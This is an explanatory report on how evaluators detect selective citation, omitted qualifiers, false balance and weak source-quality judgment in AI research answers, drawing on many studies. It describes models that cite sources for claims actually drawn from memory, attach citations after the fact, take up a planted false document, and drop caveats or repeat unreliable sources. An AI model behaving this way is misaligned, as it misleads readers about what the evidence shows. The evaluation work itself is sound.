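The four models that did well without the false document lost 66 to 88 percentage points when it was added. They had no reason to favour the wrong supplier and usually named the right one without the document, so convenience is a more likely explanation than a preferred answer. GPT-5.4 made 4.5 searches on average with the false document in the collection and 7.1 without it. It found at least one true record in every run, but it found a complete set in only 16% of runs with the false document, compared with 45% without it.

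Further tests on GPT-5.4 support this explanation. In the baseline run, it got 12 of the 100 tasks right with the false document present. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a document that stated the right answer directly, it got 63 right. When they gave it all the records at once, with no searching, it got 91 right despite the false document. A general instruction to verify evidence raised the score only to 28. Instructions that specifically warned it to check summaries against records raised the score to 64 and 67, but an agent on the open web would rarely get such a specific warning.

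In the invented example, the supporting studies might have "X raises the risk of Y" in their abstracts, while the opposing studies report a null result in a table. A model that cites whatever is quickest to use would then cite mostly supporting studies, even if it had no preference for answering yes.

### Reversing the sources to detect an early draft

If the model settled on yes before it read anything, changing the studies it cited should make little difference to its answer. An evaluator can remove those studies or reverse their results, then ask the question again. For the invented answer, the pool would change as follows:

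| Change | Supporting | Contrary | Evidence direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Remove the six cited studies | 4 | 10 | -0.43 |
| Reverse the six cited studies | 4 | 16 | -0.60 |

A model that follows the evidence should now lean towards no. If it still argues for yes and cites the four supporting studies that remain, its preferred answer probably determined which sources it chose. Removing only one of the six would reveal little, because the other five would still support the same answer.

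Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran a reversal test on individual facts. They took a value that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, usually a date, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. A model that gave the false value had used the passages, while one that repeated the original had relied on memory. Across six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims the test could classify came from memory. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of those claims had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages.

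Those citations misstate where the claim came from, but ordinary checks can't detect them because the cited page does support the claim before the edit. An automatic support checker did no better than guessing at telling the two kinds of claim apart. Measuring how much removing a passage lowered a claim's probability did only slightly better, probably because other passages or the model's memory could still supply the value.

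The experiment also shows how a reversal test can go wrong. At first, Abbas and colleagues edited the passages but not their titles, so a model could read the original value in a heading and appear to have remembered it. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates of reliance on memory. When they moved dates by two to five years, one model relied on memory for 4.6% of claims, compared with 16.3% when they moved dates by more than a century. An evaluator who reverses a study should therefore change its title, abstract and tables together, and keep the new result believable.

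Capable models may also notice the edit. In about a quarter of cases, the largest model gave the false value from the passage, added the value it remembered, and said that the source seemed wrong. That is good behaviour, and an evaluator should record it separately from ignoring the source. Current commercial models are far larger than any in this experiment and might point out such errors more often.

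A related test checks whether a model attaches citations after the fact, which *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls post-rationalization. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added four consecutive words from a model's answer to a passage it had not cited for that claim, then ran the question again. In one case, the model had correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. When they added words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead, although the article was still available.

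Citations moved to the planted words for 9.1% to 14.8% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents trained to give correct answers did no better overall than the model they started from. But the altered passage contains part of the claim, so the model may have chosen its citation by matching words. That would be careless, but it wouldn't prove that the model had written its answer before choosing a citation.

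Khan and Bhuyan also show why planting tests need a control. In another version of the test, they added the words to passages that the answer already cited for a different sentence, so the citation rate without the planted words was 100% by selection. With the planted words, the model cited those passages 79% to 90% of the time, which would look alarming without that baseline.

Reversal tests cannot separate the effect of an early draft from that of a prior belief, since either could keep the answer at yes. To separate them, the evaluator can use made-up topics and assign the draft at random. Half the runs begin with a paragraph arguing for yes and half with one arguing for no, presented as the model's own earlier work. If the cited sets then average +0.3 and -0.2 respectively, the draft has an effect of 0.5 that prior knowledge cannot explain. Xiao and Yu instead asked models to state a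 hypothesis in one sentence before searching, which had smaller and less consistent effects than a user's suggestion. A full draft might have more influence than one sentence, particularly if the model has to revise it instead of starting again.

*Failing to Falsify* suggests how an early guess could steer a search. Eleven models had to discover a hidden rule about three numbers. At each turn, a model stated its current guess, proposed three numbers, and learned whether they fitted the rule. The researchers divided the number of tests that contradicted the current guess by the number that fitted it. Without special instructions, the ratio ran from 0.14 to 0.72, so every model mostly tested numbers that fitted its guess. Models with higher ratios tended to find the rule more often. Prompts adapted from psychology, such as an instruction to try the opposite of the last example, raised the average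 success rate from 42% to 56%.

An evaluator could calculate a similar ratio from a search log. If a model ran six queries for evidence that X raises the risk of Y and one for evidence that it doesn't, the ratio would be 1/6, or about 0.17. A low ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the model found only supporting evidence, because a search for "X raises risk of Y" may return a trial that found no effect. The evaluator should therefore also count the contrary studies each query returned.

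## Checking what was left out of a quoted source

The tests so far mostly check whether an answer cites a source. A model can also select within a source by quoting one sentence and dropping the next. An answer that cited all 20 studies on the invented question could still mislead if it took only the favourable lines from each. An outcome matrix will catch unmentioned results, but an answer can also drop a qualifier or limitation, or present a subgroup's result as if it held for everyone.

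### Three accurate quotations from one abstract

Imagine that one of the ten contrary studies, Study K, has this abstract:

> We followed 2,400 children for five years. Children exposed to X were more likely to develop Y (12% against 9%). This difference disappeared after we adjusted for parental smoking. Among the 310 children with a family history of Y, exposure to X was associated with a higher risk, but we had not planned this comparison. Overall, our results do not suggest that X causes Y.

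An answer that argues for yes might quote it three times:

1. The researchers "followed 2,400 children for five years".
2. In children with a family history of Y, "exposure to X went with a higher risk".
3. "Children exposed to X were more likely to develop Y".

All three quotations match the abstract word for word. The first is fair. The second omits that the researchers hadn't planned the comparison, so a reader will probably trust it too much. Without its opening words, a reader would also mistake a subgroup result for the main one. The third reverses the sense of the study, because the next sentence in the abstract explains the difference away. An evaluator who only compared cited with uncited sources would even give the answer credit for citing a contrary study.

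Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, point out that when an answer consists of word-for-word quotations, the reader only has to check that none is out of context, though this still requires opening the source. The quotations in their test system averaged 14.5 words, which leaves little room for a qualifier from the next sentence. They also note that most research on cited answers aims for a looser standard, in which each sentence conveys no more than its sources do. This standard lets a model remove "extraneous" information, so whether it allows a misleading omission depends on what counts as extraneous.

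Software that looks for mismatched quotations may not help with the third quotation, because the same sentence appears in the abstract. *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained to find headline quotations that change the speaker's meaning so much that they match no quotation in the article itself.

### Quotation errors in medical journals

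Medical researchers have checked each other's quotations since the 1980s. They use "quotation" to mean any claim that a paper attributes to a source, whether or not it repeats the source's words. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies covering 32,074 quotations. They estimated that 16.9% were wrong in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%).

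| Type of error | Share of quotations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Major: seriously misrepresents the source | 8.0% | A claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, citing sources that never mention the syndrome |
| Minor: a factual slip that doesn't contradict the claim | 7.8% | "42 patients", where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients |
| Secondary: cites a paper that was itself citing the original | 5.3% | A narrative review cited for another team's figure |

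The three rates come from different subsets of the studies, so they don't add up to the total. Definitions also varied between studies, and a new study could plausibly find a total anywhere from 5% to 46%. When two people graded the same quotations, they agreed fairly well (average kappa of 0.73 in the seven studies that reported it).

Accuracy has not improved over time, although the published figures might suggest it has. The same researchers' earlier review, Jergas and Baethge (2015), *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, put the total error rate at 25.4%. But many studies had reported only how many references they checked, and papers often cite a reference more than once. The newer analysis assumes 1.56 quotations per reference in those studies, and the same assumption lowers the 2015 estimate to 17.0%. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, which used stricter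 criteria for including studies, estimated 14.5% and classed about two-thirds of the content errors as major.

Graders would probably call the third quotation from Study K a major error, as they would the citation diversion that Greenberg described. They might call the second a minor error or pass it. The published rates don't show how many errors were omissions, because the grades measure how serious an error is and not how it arose. The rates do give a rough human baseline, with around one claim in 12 in the medical literature seriously misrepresenting its source. A model that quotes from papers will therefore sometimes repeat a person's misquotation.

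### How language models lose qualifiers

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries broadened a result by turning a finding about some participants into a statement about a whole category ("parental warmth is protective"), putting a past-tense result in the present tense, or turning a finding into a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. On a set of medical articles, the odds of a summary containing a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for the models as for expert writers.

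Asking for accuracy didn't help. ChatGPT-4o's summaries of 100 medical abstracts had 45 more broad conclusions than the originals after a plain request, and 60 more after an instruction to avoid inaccuracies. The Claude models' summaries showed no detectable difference from the originals. All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier. The evidence would sometimes justify the broader wording, but Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether it did.

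Dropping qualifiers is not necessarily selective either. A model that drops them from every study makes its answer overconfident without favouring a side, because it also overstates contrary findings. For example, it might turn "we found no significant difference in this sample" into "X does not affect Y".

There is stronger reason to worry about one-sided loss in health searches. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* that an answer can be accurate line by line, with good citations, and still leave a patient with a different impression than the source would have. They put 178 queries to Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity. Both systems always mentioned the dispute when a query was just the name of a disputed diagnosis, but when it asked for the symptoms, which presupposes that the condition exists, Google mentioned the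 dispute in 56% of answers and Perplexity in 69%.

They also asked why various medical procedures were safe and why the same procedures were dangerous. The answers to the two versions cited mostly different pages (average Jaccard overlap 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity), and when they cited the same page, they used different parts of it. One answer about whether to have a double mastectomy cited a page for the statement that many patients choose the operation for personal reasons, such as wanting to avoid the cancer's return. According to the same page, the operation prevents cancer no better than less invasive surgery, except in high-risk patients with certain mutations.

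Wong and colleagues consider the objection that a system should return what the user asked for, since someone who searches for complications may already know the benefits. They reply that people tend to search for what they already believe, and that better health literacy doesn't fully prevent this. The objection seems reasonable for omitted benefits but weaker for omitted complication rates, because a worried patient also wants to know how often complications happen. For queries about complications, Google's answers gave any such rate 4% of the time and Perplexity's 5%, but these percentages don't show how many of the cited pages contained a rate that the answer could have used. An evaluator has to check the pages themselves to find out.

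### Listing the facts and checking each one

The procedure has four steps:

1. From the source alone, list every fact that bears on the claim, including qualifiers, subgroup sizes and limitations.
2. Mark each fact as favourable, unfavourable or neutral to the claim, and grade its importance.
3. Read the answer, and mark each fact as present or absent.
4. Compare the omission rates for favourable and unfavourable facts of similar importance.

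It is best to finish the first two steps before anyone sees the answer, for the same reason that screeners shouldn't see it when they build a candidate pool. Here is the list for Study K, with the claim that X raises the risk of Y:

| Fact | Bearing on the claim | In the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 children, five years | Neutral | Present |
| Exposed children developed Y more often | Favourable | Present |
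| Difference disappeared after adjustment | Unfavourable | Absent |
| Higher risk with a family history of Y | Favourable | Present |
| Family-history comparison was unplanned | Unfavourable | Absent |
| Overall, no sign that X causes Y | Unfavourable | Absent |

The answer keeps both favourable facts and omits all three unfavourable ones. An answer that kept two of the five facts at random would keep exactly those two one time in ten, so a single abstract proves little. Over 40 sources, the answers might omit 30 of 120 favourable facts (25%) and 84 of 140 unfavourable ones (60%). That 35-point gap would be hard to explain by chance, though the evaluator should calculate its margin of error by resampling whole sources, because facts from the same paper tend to be kept or omitted together.

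The importance of an omitted detail matters because any summary drops minor details, and limitations are often minor. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes a strict test for claims taken from a longer text. Missing context is a problem only if including it would change the verdict on the claim from true to false, or the reverse. Omitting the adjustment for smoking clearly counts as a problem under this test. Omitting the unplanned comparison may not, since mentioning it would weaken the claim without refuting it. An evaluator of selective quotation probably needs a middle grade for facts like this, because an answer can mislead by dropping several of them even if no single one would reverse its conclusion.

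### Why LLM judges overlook omissions

A simpler approach is to give an LLM judge the source and the answer and ask whether anything important is missing. Judges do this badly, partly because importance is debatable and partly because models often fail to notice missing text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asked for the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. Scores combined the share of missing lines a model found with the share of its answers that were right. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2%, and GPT-4o averaged 42.0%. When the researchers inserted extra lines instead of removing them, the three models they tested found nearly all the insertions in poems and most of those in code. Scores for removed lines were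 56.9% lower on average than scores for inserted lines.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model connects each piece of text with others. Attention works through "keys" that belong to the text, so a missing line has no key. Putting a visible placeholder at each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average, which fits this explanation. An evaluator can't use that remedy, because placing the placeholders requires already knowing where the omissions are.

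These models are more than a year old, and a line-by-line comparison is easier than comparing a paper with a paraphrase. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on a more realistic task. AI scribes draft a doctor's notes from a consultation, and human audits find that omissions are their most common error. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean version and one containing a single error. In 298 pairs the error was a missing fact, and in the other 202 it was something added or altered. A judge read the transcript and scored both versions.

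Eight judge designs ranked the flawed note below the clean one 79–94% of the time when the flaw was added or altered content, counting ties as half. For omissions the figure was 50–63%, and guessing would give 50%. In practice a judge sees only one version of a note. In that setting, the best of the designs that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean ones. Two designs that answered yes or no flagged over 40% of notes with omissions, but also about 32% of clean ones.

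Fox and colleagues tried rewording the instructions, asking the judge eight times and having software optimise the prompt. These changes mostly made the judge flag more or fewer notes of both kinds. Giving judges more room to reason helped with some prompts, and raised one judge's paired score from 57% to 67%. A judge from the Gemini family also did better on single notes, catching about 20% of omissions with few false alarms, but it still found added or altered content far more easily than missing content. People may not share this weakness, since doctors in an earlier study of AI-drafted messages to patients caught roughly a quarter to a third of errors of both kinds.

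### Turning absence into presence checks

The remedy that worked was the fact list. An open question about what is missing gives the judge no text to examine, while "does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" can be answered by looking for a particular thing. Fox and colleagues built this into a pipeline:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 on average.
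2. A second step removes duplicates and unsupported facts, and grades the rest by severity.
3. A model checks whether the note contains each fact fully, partly or not at all.
4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The pipeline caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of clean ones. When the omitted fact was critical, it caught 39.7%. A single prompt that told the model to list the facts and then check them, with enough room to reason, caught 36.9% of notes with an omission, with 6.2% false alarms, at about a tenth of the cost per note. But the single prompt returns only a score, while the pipeline names the missing fact.

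Giving a judge the list of facts helped less than checking each fact separately. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its paired score rose from 57% to 63%, compared with 79% for a simpler version of the pipeline that checked each fact separately. Averaging the separate checks also made them much less useful, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes an average. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. At the same false alarm rate (2.1%), a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%. An evaluator who audits quotations should likewise keep the verdict on each fact rather than combine the verdicts into a coverage score.

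One objection is that the pipeline may have had an unfair advantage because it resembles the way the researchers built the test. They answer that a separate recipe with different prompts did about as well on paired scores, and that a doctor who didn't know which method had produced which answer agreed with the pipeline on all ten disputed notes. However, the doctor was one of the paper's authors, and ten notes is a small sample.

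Most omissions still go undetected. Detection is worst for facts that the note states twice, when the main statement is missing but a restatement remains elsewhere. Of 57 such omissions, the pipeline caught none and the single prompt caught four. In about 90% of these cases, the restatement was under a different heading. A research report could have a similar problem if it states a result without its limitation, then mentions the limitation 20 paragraphs later. A check for whether the limitation is present would pass the report, but a reader who stopped at the result would be misled. Recording where each fact appears, and whether each qualifier is next to the claim it qualifies, might catch this.

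The thresholds also failed on real notes, which tend to lack several facts at once. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of real notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of real notes that had passed an earlier review. Some of the notes in the second group may have had omissions that the review missed. The pipeline only looks for missing facts, so it is worse than an ordinary judge at detecting invented ones and has to run alongside a check of citation support.

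A weak detector can still be useful for comparing favourable with unfavourable omissions. If it found a quarter of the omissions on each side, the invented rates of 25% and 60% would look like about 6% and 15%. The gap would be much smaller, but the same side would still have the higher rate. The comparison fails if the detector misses one kind of fact more often, such as when it finds missing numbers more easily than missing caveats. An evaluator can test for this by deleting known facts of both kinds from complete answers.

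### Changing one fact in the source

COVERAGE-TRACE, which Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) describe in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, avoids asking a judge at all. It changes one fact in the source and measures how much less likely a model then finds the existing summary. The earlier reversal tests also changed the source, but they had the model write a new answer. Here the summary stays fixed:

change = average log-likelihood given the original source - average log-likelihood given the altered source

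The average is over the summary's tokens (words or parts of words). In Study K, the evaluator could replace "disappeared" with "persisted" in the sentence about smoking. The average for an answer that reports the adjustment might then fall by 0.15, from -1.20 to -1.35. For an answer that leaves it out, the average might fall by only 0.02, from -1.10 to -1.12, which suggests that the answer doesn't depend on that fact. Repeating this with several replacements makes the result less dependent on any one edit.

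The researchers tested the method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, one that included a given fact and one that omitted it. They measured how often the method ranked a summary with the omission as more suspicious than one without it; a score of 0.5 is what guessing would give. The method scored 0.764 to 0.825 with four open models, compared with 0.640 for the best method that only read the text. Deleting an unrelated passage gave scores near 0.5, so the method responds to the chosen fact.

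But rewording a fact without changing its meaning also changed the summary's likelihood. After the researchers subtracted this effect, the version with one replacement fell from 0.713–0.779 to 0.591–0.624, losing more than half its advantage over guessing. An answer that paraphrases a caveat could therefore look as if it had left the caveat out. The method needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, although an evaluator can have an open model score another model's answer. Someone must also name the fact beforehand, so the method can replace the third step of the procedure but not the first two.

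### Deciding which facts belong in an answer

Long sources contain hundreds of facts, and someone has to decide which ones an answer should mention. Research on news addressed this problem first. Jaradat, Zhang and Li (2024), in *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting*, compared articles about the same event from outlets with different political leanings. They pooled the articles' statements, identified the important ones, and treated those that an article left out as cherry-picked. They trained a model to recognise importance using statements from 82 controversial events, labelled by ten people.

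A model that saw only the statement judged its importance correctly 62% of the time, and adding 100 words from another report raised this to 85%. The best model reached 90%, with an F1 score of 0.89 (F1 balances missed statements against false alarms). A combined summary of two opposed articles worked about as well as one neutral report.

Those figures measure the judgment of importance. The evidence that the full method detects bias is weaker. Its scores for outlets correlated only weakly to moderately with two published ratings of media bias (0.28 and 0.32), and neither correlation was statistically significant. The method also counts every important statement that an article lacks, whichever side it helps, so a short article can score badly without favouring anyone. An evaluator who borrows the idea should label each missing statement by the side it helps. A later system, *Latent Causal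 Void* (2026), writes out the missing fact in words when it compares an article with its context, which would make that labelling easier.

Model answers can be compared with each other in the same way. If nine of ten summaries of Study K mention the adjustment for smoking, its absence from the tenth is easy to notice. But if all ten omit it, comparing them won't reveal the omission, so the summaries still have to be checked against the source.

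*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) instead learns what is important from clinicians' past summaries. It uses the records of 5,000 hospital admissions, each with a clinician's summary, to train a model to predict which of the records' 2.9 million sentences a clinician's summary would reflect. For a new AI-written summary, the system picks the 100 sentences most likely to belong in it, and an LLM judge checks whether the summary covers each one. The sentences it doesn't cover become candidate omissions.

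Two doctors reviewed the top ten candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries without knowing which system had produced them. At least one doctor confirmed an average of 5.64 omissions per summary from OmitEHR, compared with 3.32 from a system in which an LLM also judged importance. Both doctors confirmed an average of 2.84 from OmitEHR and 0.68 from the other system. OmitEHR cost about one-sixth as much, at $0.03 to $0.13 per summary, because its judge checks only 100 sentences however long the record is.

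The study covers one hospital and does not measure how many omissions OmitEHR missed. The doctors saw a short machine-written explanation with each candidate and reviewed no deliberately wrong candidates, so they may have confirmed too many. For research papers, learning from past practice has the same drawback as building a candidate pool from reference lists. A model trained on reviews that leave out null results would not flag an answer that also left them out.

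## Deciding whether an omission was justified

An evaluator who knows what a model left out still has to decide whether leaving it out was wrong. The easiest way is to count the sources the answer cites on each side, but this only works when the evidence is about even. If 97 studies supported a claim and three opposed it, an answer citing three from each side would mislead its reader more than one citing six supporting studies.

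### False balance

False balance means presenting two positions as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) traces it to journalists' well-meant habit of giving both sides. This habit works for opinions, where no answer is objectively correct, but causes problems when reporters apply it to facts.

Climate change is the best-measured case. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility* (Petersen, Vincent and Westerling, 2019) compared 386 prominent contrarians, including academics, politicians and business people, with 386 highly cited climate scientists. Only 224 of the contrarians had published any research in the database, so the last two rows compare those 224 with the 224 most-cited scientists.

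| | Contrarians | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Articles in all media | 26,072 | 17,530 |
| Articles in 30 mainstream outlets | 2,482 | 2,463 |
| Research papers | 3,367 | 12,665 |
| Citations to those papers | 130,833 | 992,206 |

The scientists had 7.6 times as many citations, but the contrarians appeared in 49% more media articles. Mainstream outlets gave the two groups almost equal coverage. When the researchers compared only the 224 published contrarians with the 224 scientists, the scientists received just 38% more coverage in those outlets.

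The researchers' choice of groups exaggerates the contrast. They picked scientists by citations but took contrarians from conference speakers, a contrarian report's lead authors and a website that profiles prominent contrarians. Many of these contrarians would be in the news anyway. Citations are also an imperfect measure of standing, since the critical papers in Greenberg's network had good data but few citations. Still, earlier research that Petersen and colleagues cite found only 2–3% of climate researchers unconvinced that humans are changing the climate, which is hard to reconcile with equal coverage.

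A model that samples web pages evenly could reproduce the media's proportions. If 3% of the evidence is contrary, six citations in proportion would include 0.18 contrary ones, so the right number is usually none. The software in *Factual Yet One-Sided* gives the model a fixed quota of two supporting documents, two opposing and one neutral, whatever the state of the evidence. Its designers intended it for controversies with no accepted answer, where it seems to help. On ordinary document collections, it raised a judge's rating for coverage of arguments from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5, with no detectable loss of accuracy. On a settled question, the same quota would make 40% of the documents contrary.

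Automatic measures can have a similar flaw. *ConflictScore* (2026) measures how models handle conflicting documents, but it treats all documents as equally reliable, so a conspiracy website counts as much as a medical authority.

A model might also give false balance to please a user who doubts the science. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) looked for this in three models and didn't find it. When users expressed scepticism, Llama used language asserting a consensus roughly three times as often, while Mistral's answers barely changed.

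### Three questions about an omitted source

An evaluator can ask three questions about each omission, in this order:

1. Was the source eligible, and could the model have reached it?
2. Is it weaker than the cited sources, by a standard applied equally to both sides?
3. Would including it change the conclusion, or how confidently the answer states it?

The candidate pool and the search log are usually enough to answer question 1. In the invented example, the model opened four of the contrary studies, so those were clearly available. The other six need checking. If a study was behind a paywall or came out after the search, the model isn't to blame for leaving it out, but if it knew of a relevant study it couldn't open, it should say so. A study that one more search would have found counts as available, because otherwise a model could excuse any omission by searching badly.

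Question 2 also requires looking at the cited sources. Suppose the model's stated reason for leaving out a contrary study is that parents, not doctors, reported the diagnoses. That reason is fair only if none of the six cited studies relied on parents' reports. Unequal standards can also appear in an answer's wording. The scoring guide in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) gives the example of calling one side's source a "respected analyst" and the other's a "partisan blogger".

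The evaluator can check this more directly with the matched studies used to test for prior belief, by asking the model to rate the methods of each version in a separate session. The methods are identical, so the ratings should be too. If the version with the contrary finding consistently gets a lower rating, the model's standard depends on what the study found.

### Weighting the pool by quality

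If some of the omitted studies really are weaker, the evaluator can give each study a weight and recalculate the pool's direction:

weighted direction = (supporting weight - contrary weight) / (supporting weight + contrary weight)

Suppose that eight of the ten contrary studies in the invented example have serious flaws and get a weight of 0.25, while the other 12 studies get a weight of 1. Then:

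- supporting weight = 10 × 1 = 10
- contrary weight = (2 × 1) + (8 × 0.25) = 4
- weighted direction = (10 - 4)/(10 + 4) = +0.43
- contrary citations out of six, in proportion to weight = 6 × 4/14 = 1.7

The evidence now leans towards yes, so an answer leaning the same way would be fair. But this answer cited no contrary studies, when it should have cited one or two. If someone drew six studies one at a time, with each remaining study's chance proportional to its weight, all six would support yes 7% of the time, compared with 0.5% under equal weights. Accounting for study quality therefore makes the omission look less suspicious but doesn't fully excuse it.

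Evaluators would expect the answer to cite at least one contrary study, whatever weight they give the eight flawed studies. A weight of 0.5 would give 2.25 contrary citations out of six. A weight of 0 would give one, which would be one of the two good contrary studies.

### How weights can be biased

The choice of which flaws to penalise matters much more. Suppose that the eight flawed contrary studies relied on parents' reports, and that six of the supporting studies had fewer than 500 children. Reducing a study's weight to 0.25 for either flaw gives these results:

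| Flaw penalised | Supporting weight | Contrary weight | Weighted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Parents' reports | 10 | 4 | +0.43 |
| Small sample | 5.5 | 10 | -0.29 |
| Both | 5.5 | 4 | +0.16 |

All four choices are defensible, so someone who already knew the studies' results could pick whichever one supported their view, perhaps without noticing, because flaws are easier to see in studies they disagree with. The evaluator should therefore write down the criteria and weights before seeing the results or the model's answer. It also helps to hide the results from the people who grade the studies, and to report the unweighted direction next to the weighted one.

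Fixing the weights early doesn't correct a criterion that favours one side. Journal prestige and citation counts are risky because a study can gain both by reporting positive results. Criteria based on methods, such as how researchers measured the outcome and how many participants dropped out, are safer.

### Whether the omission changes the conclusion

As with missing results in a systematic review, an omission matters less if adding the source would barely change the conclusion. In the invented example, leaving out the contrary studies changes the weighted direction from +0.43 to +1. "Yes" might still be the most likely answer, but the reader would be far too sure of it.

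Question 3 can also catch an important source that counting and weighting would miss. For example, a single omitted paper, one source among 21, might show that all six cited studies used the same faulty blood test, which would undermine the whole answer.

An answer doesn't have to cite every source that passes all three questions. One sentence reporting that two large studies found no link, with a citation to each, could be enough, but a vague "some studies disagree" would only be token balance.

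### Informing and arguing

How much an answer should disclose also depends on what the user asked for. A person who asks what the research shows wants something like a short research review. Systematic reviewers list the excluded studies that a reader might expect to see and explain why they excluded each one. A deep research agent could attach a similar list of the relevant sources it opened but didn't cite, with a reason for each. A short answer has no room for such a list, but it can include a sentence on what the contrary studies found and why they count for less.

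Lawyers argue for one side, but they also have duties to the court. Rule 3.3 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most US states have adopted in some form, requires lawyers to tell the court about legal authority from the controlling jurisdiction that they know is directly adverse to their client's position, if the other side hasn't disclosed it. They can still argue that the authority doesn't apply. The duty doesn't extend to unfavourable evidence or to rulings from elsewhere that don't bind the court.

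A narrow duty to disclose makes sense when an opponent is there to present the other side. In a hearing where only one side is present, the same rule requires the lawyer to tell the judge all the material facts they know, including adverse ones. Someone reading a model's answer is usually in that judge's position, because nobody else is there to object. This seems a good reason to expect more disclosure from a model that informs people than from a lawyer in an ordinary trial.

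A user may explicitly ask for one side of an argument, for example to prepare for a debate. Citing only supporting studies would then be reasonable, because the user knows what they asked for. The model must still quote the studies fairly, and it should label the text as one-sided, since the user might pass it on to people who never saw the request.

| Request | Closest standard | Is it acceptable to cite only the six supporting studies? |
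|---|---|---|
| "What does the research show about X and Y?" | Research review | No |
| "Draft a submission to a regulator arguing that X raises the risk of Y." | Lawyer in court | Only if it also discloses and answers the strongest contrary evidence |
| "Give me the best case for yes, for a debate." | Advocate's brief | Yes, if labelled as one-sided |

The second row extends the lawyer's duty to disclose from law to evidence, because a regulator may have no opposing party to supply what the submission leaves out. Leading questions belong in the first row, because a user who writes "I've read that X raises the risk of Y" has revealed a belief but hasn't asked for an argument.

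### Whether models weigh source quality

A source's quality can justify a model's omission only if the model judges quality well and acts on its judgment. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that models often recognise a better source without giving it more weight.

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) gave models documents that GPT-4o had written about made-up agencies, crimes and disasters. The documents imitated sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction and anonymous conspiratorial rants. Each document came with a matching web address or was marked as unknown, and the prompt told models to disregard untrustworthy sources. The table gives the range of error rates across sources.

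| Task | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when only an untrustworthy source has the answer | 99–100% | 99–100% | 37–71% |
| Follow the reliable source when two disagree | 10–34% | 1–28% | 3–29% |
| Keep the less reliable source's facts out of a summary | 20–79% | 41–87% | 5–67% |

The highest rates in the last row come from Reddit, which a reasonable summary might use. But the models also repeated fan fiction, even though they could identify the more reliable sources when asked. In one case, Gemini noted that a story was not a factual source, then included its invented grant programme in the summary. These models are now more than a year old. If a current model behaved the same way, an evaluator should be sceptical of the model's explanation that it left out a contrary study because the study was weak.

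Models can also be too easily impressed by statistics. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources estimated the same figure. In the main comparison, one source disagreed with the rest, and the researchers varied how it presented its estimate. In one version, it reported a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from 2,400 customers. That is impossibly narrow, since a real interval would run from about 73.3% to 76.7%. They measured the dissenter's influence like this:

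influence = (model's estimate - average of the others) / (dissenter's estimate - average of the others)

An influence score of 0 means the model followed the others, and 1 means it followed the dissenter. In one run, the others averaged about 82% and the dissenter claimed 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the dissenter's interval suspicious but still settled on 52–55%, which gives a score of 0.82 to 0.91.

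For Claude Opus 4.5, average influence was 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. Across the six models, adding impossible statistics to a description of sound methods increased influence by about 74% as much as adding valid ones. Yet all six models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time when they reviewed the claim alone. But none caught an impossible p-value from a marketing study more than 23% of the time, so some of the failure is a lack of knowledge.

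Pradhan and Goley also tried a checklist that named the exact statistical checks to make, and concluded that prompts produce only blanket scepticism. Their figures suggest the checklist did somewhat better than that for some models. With it, the influence of impossible statistics on GPT-5.4 fell from 0.48 to 0.26, while that of valid ones fell only from 0.58 to 0.54. Opus 4.5 also became more selective, but both kinds of statistics had more influence on two open models. In practice, nobody would know in advance which flaw to put on the checklist. Having the model grade each study separately before comparing them might help more, but all six models also criticised every valid claim they reviewed alone, so the grades would need calibrating.

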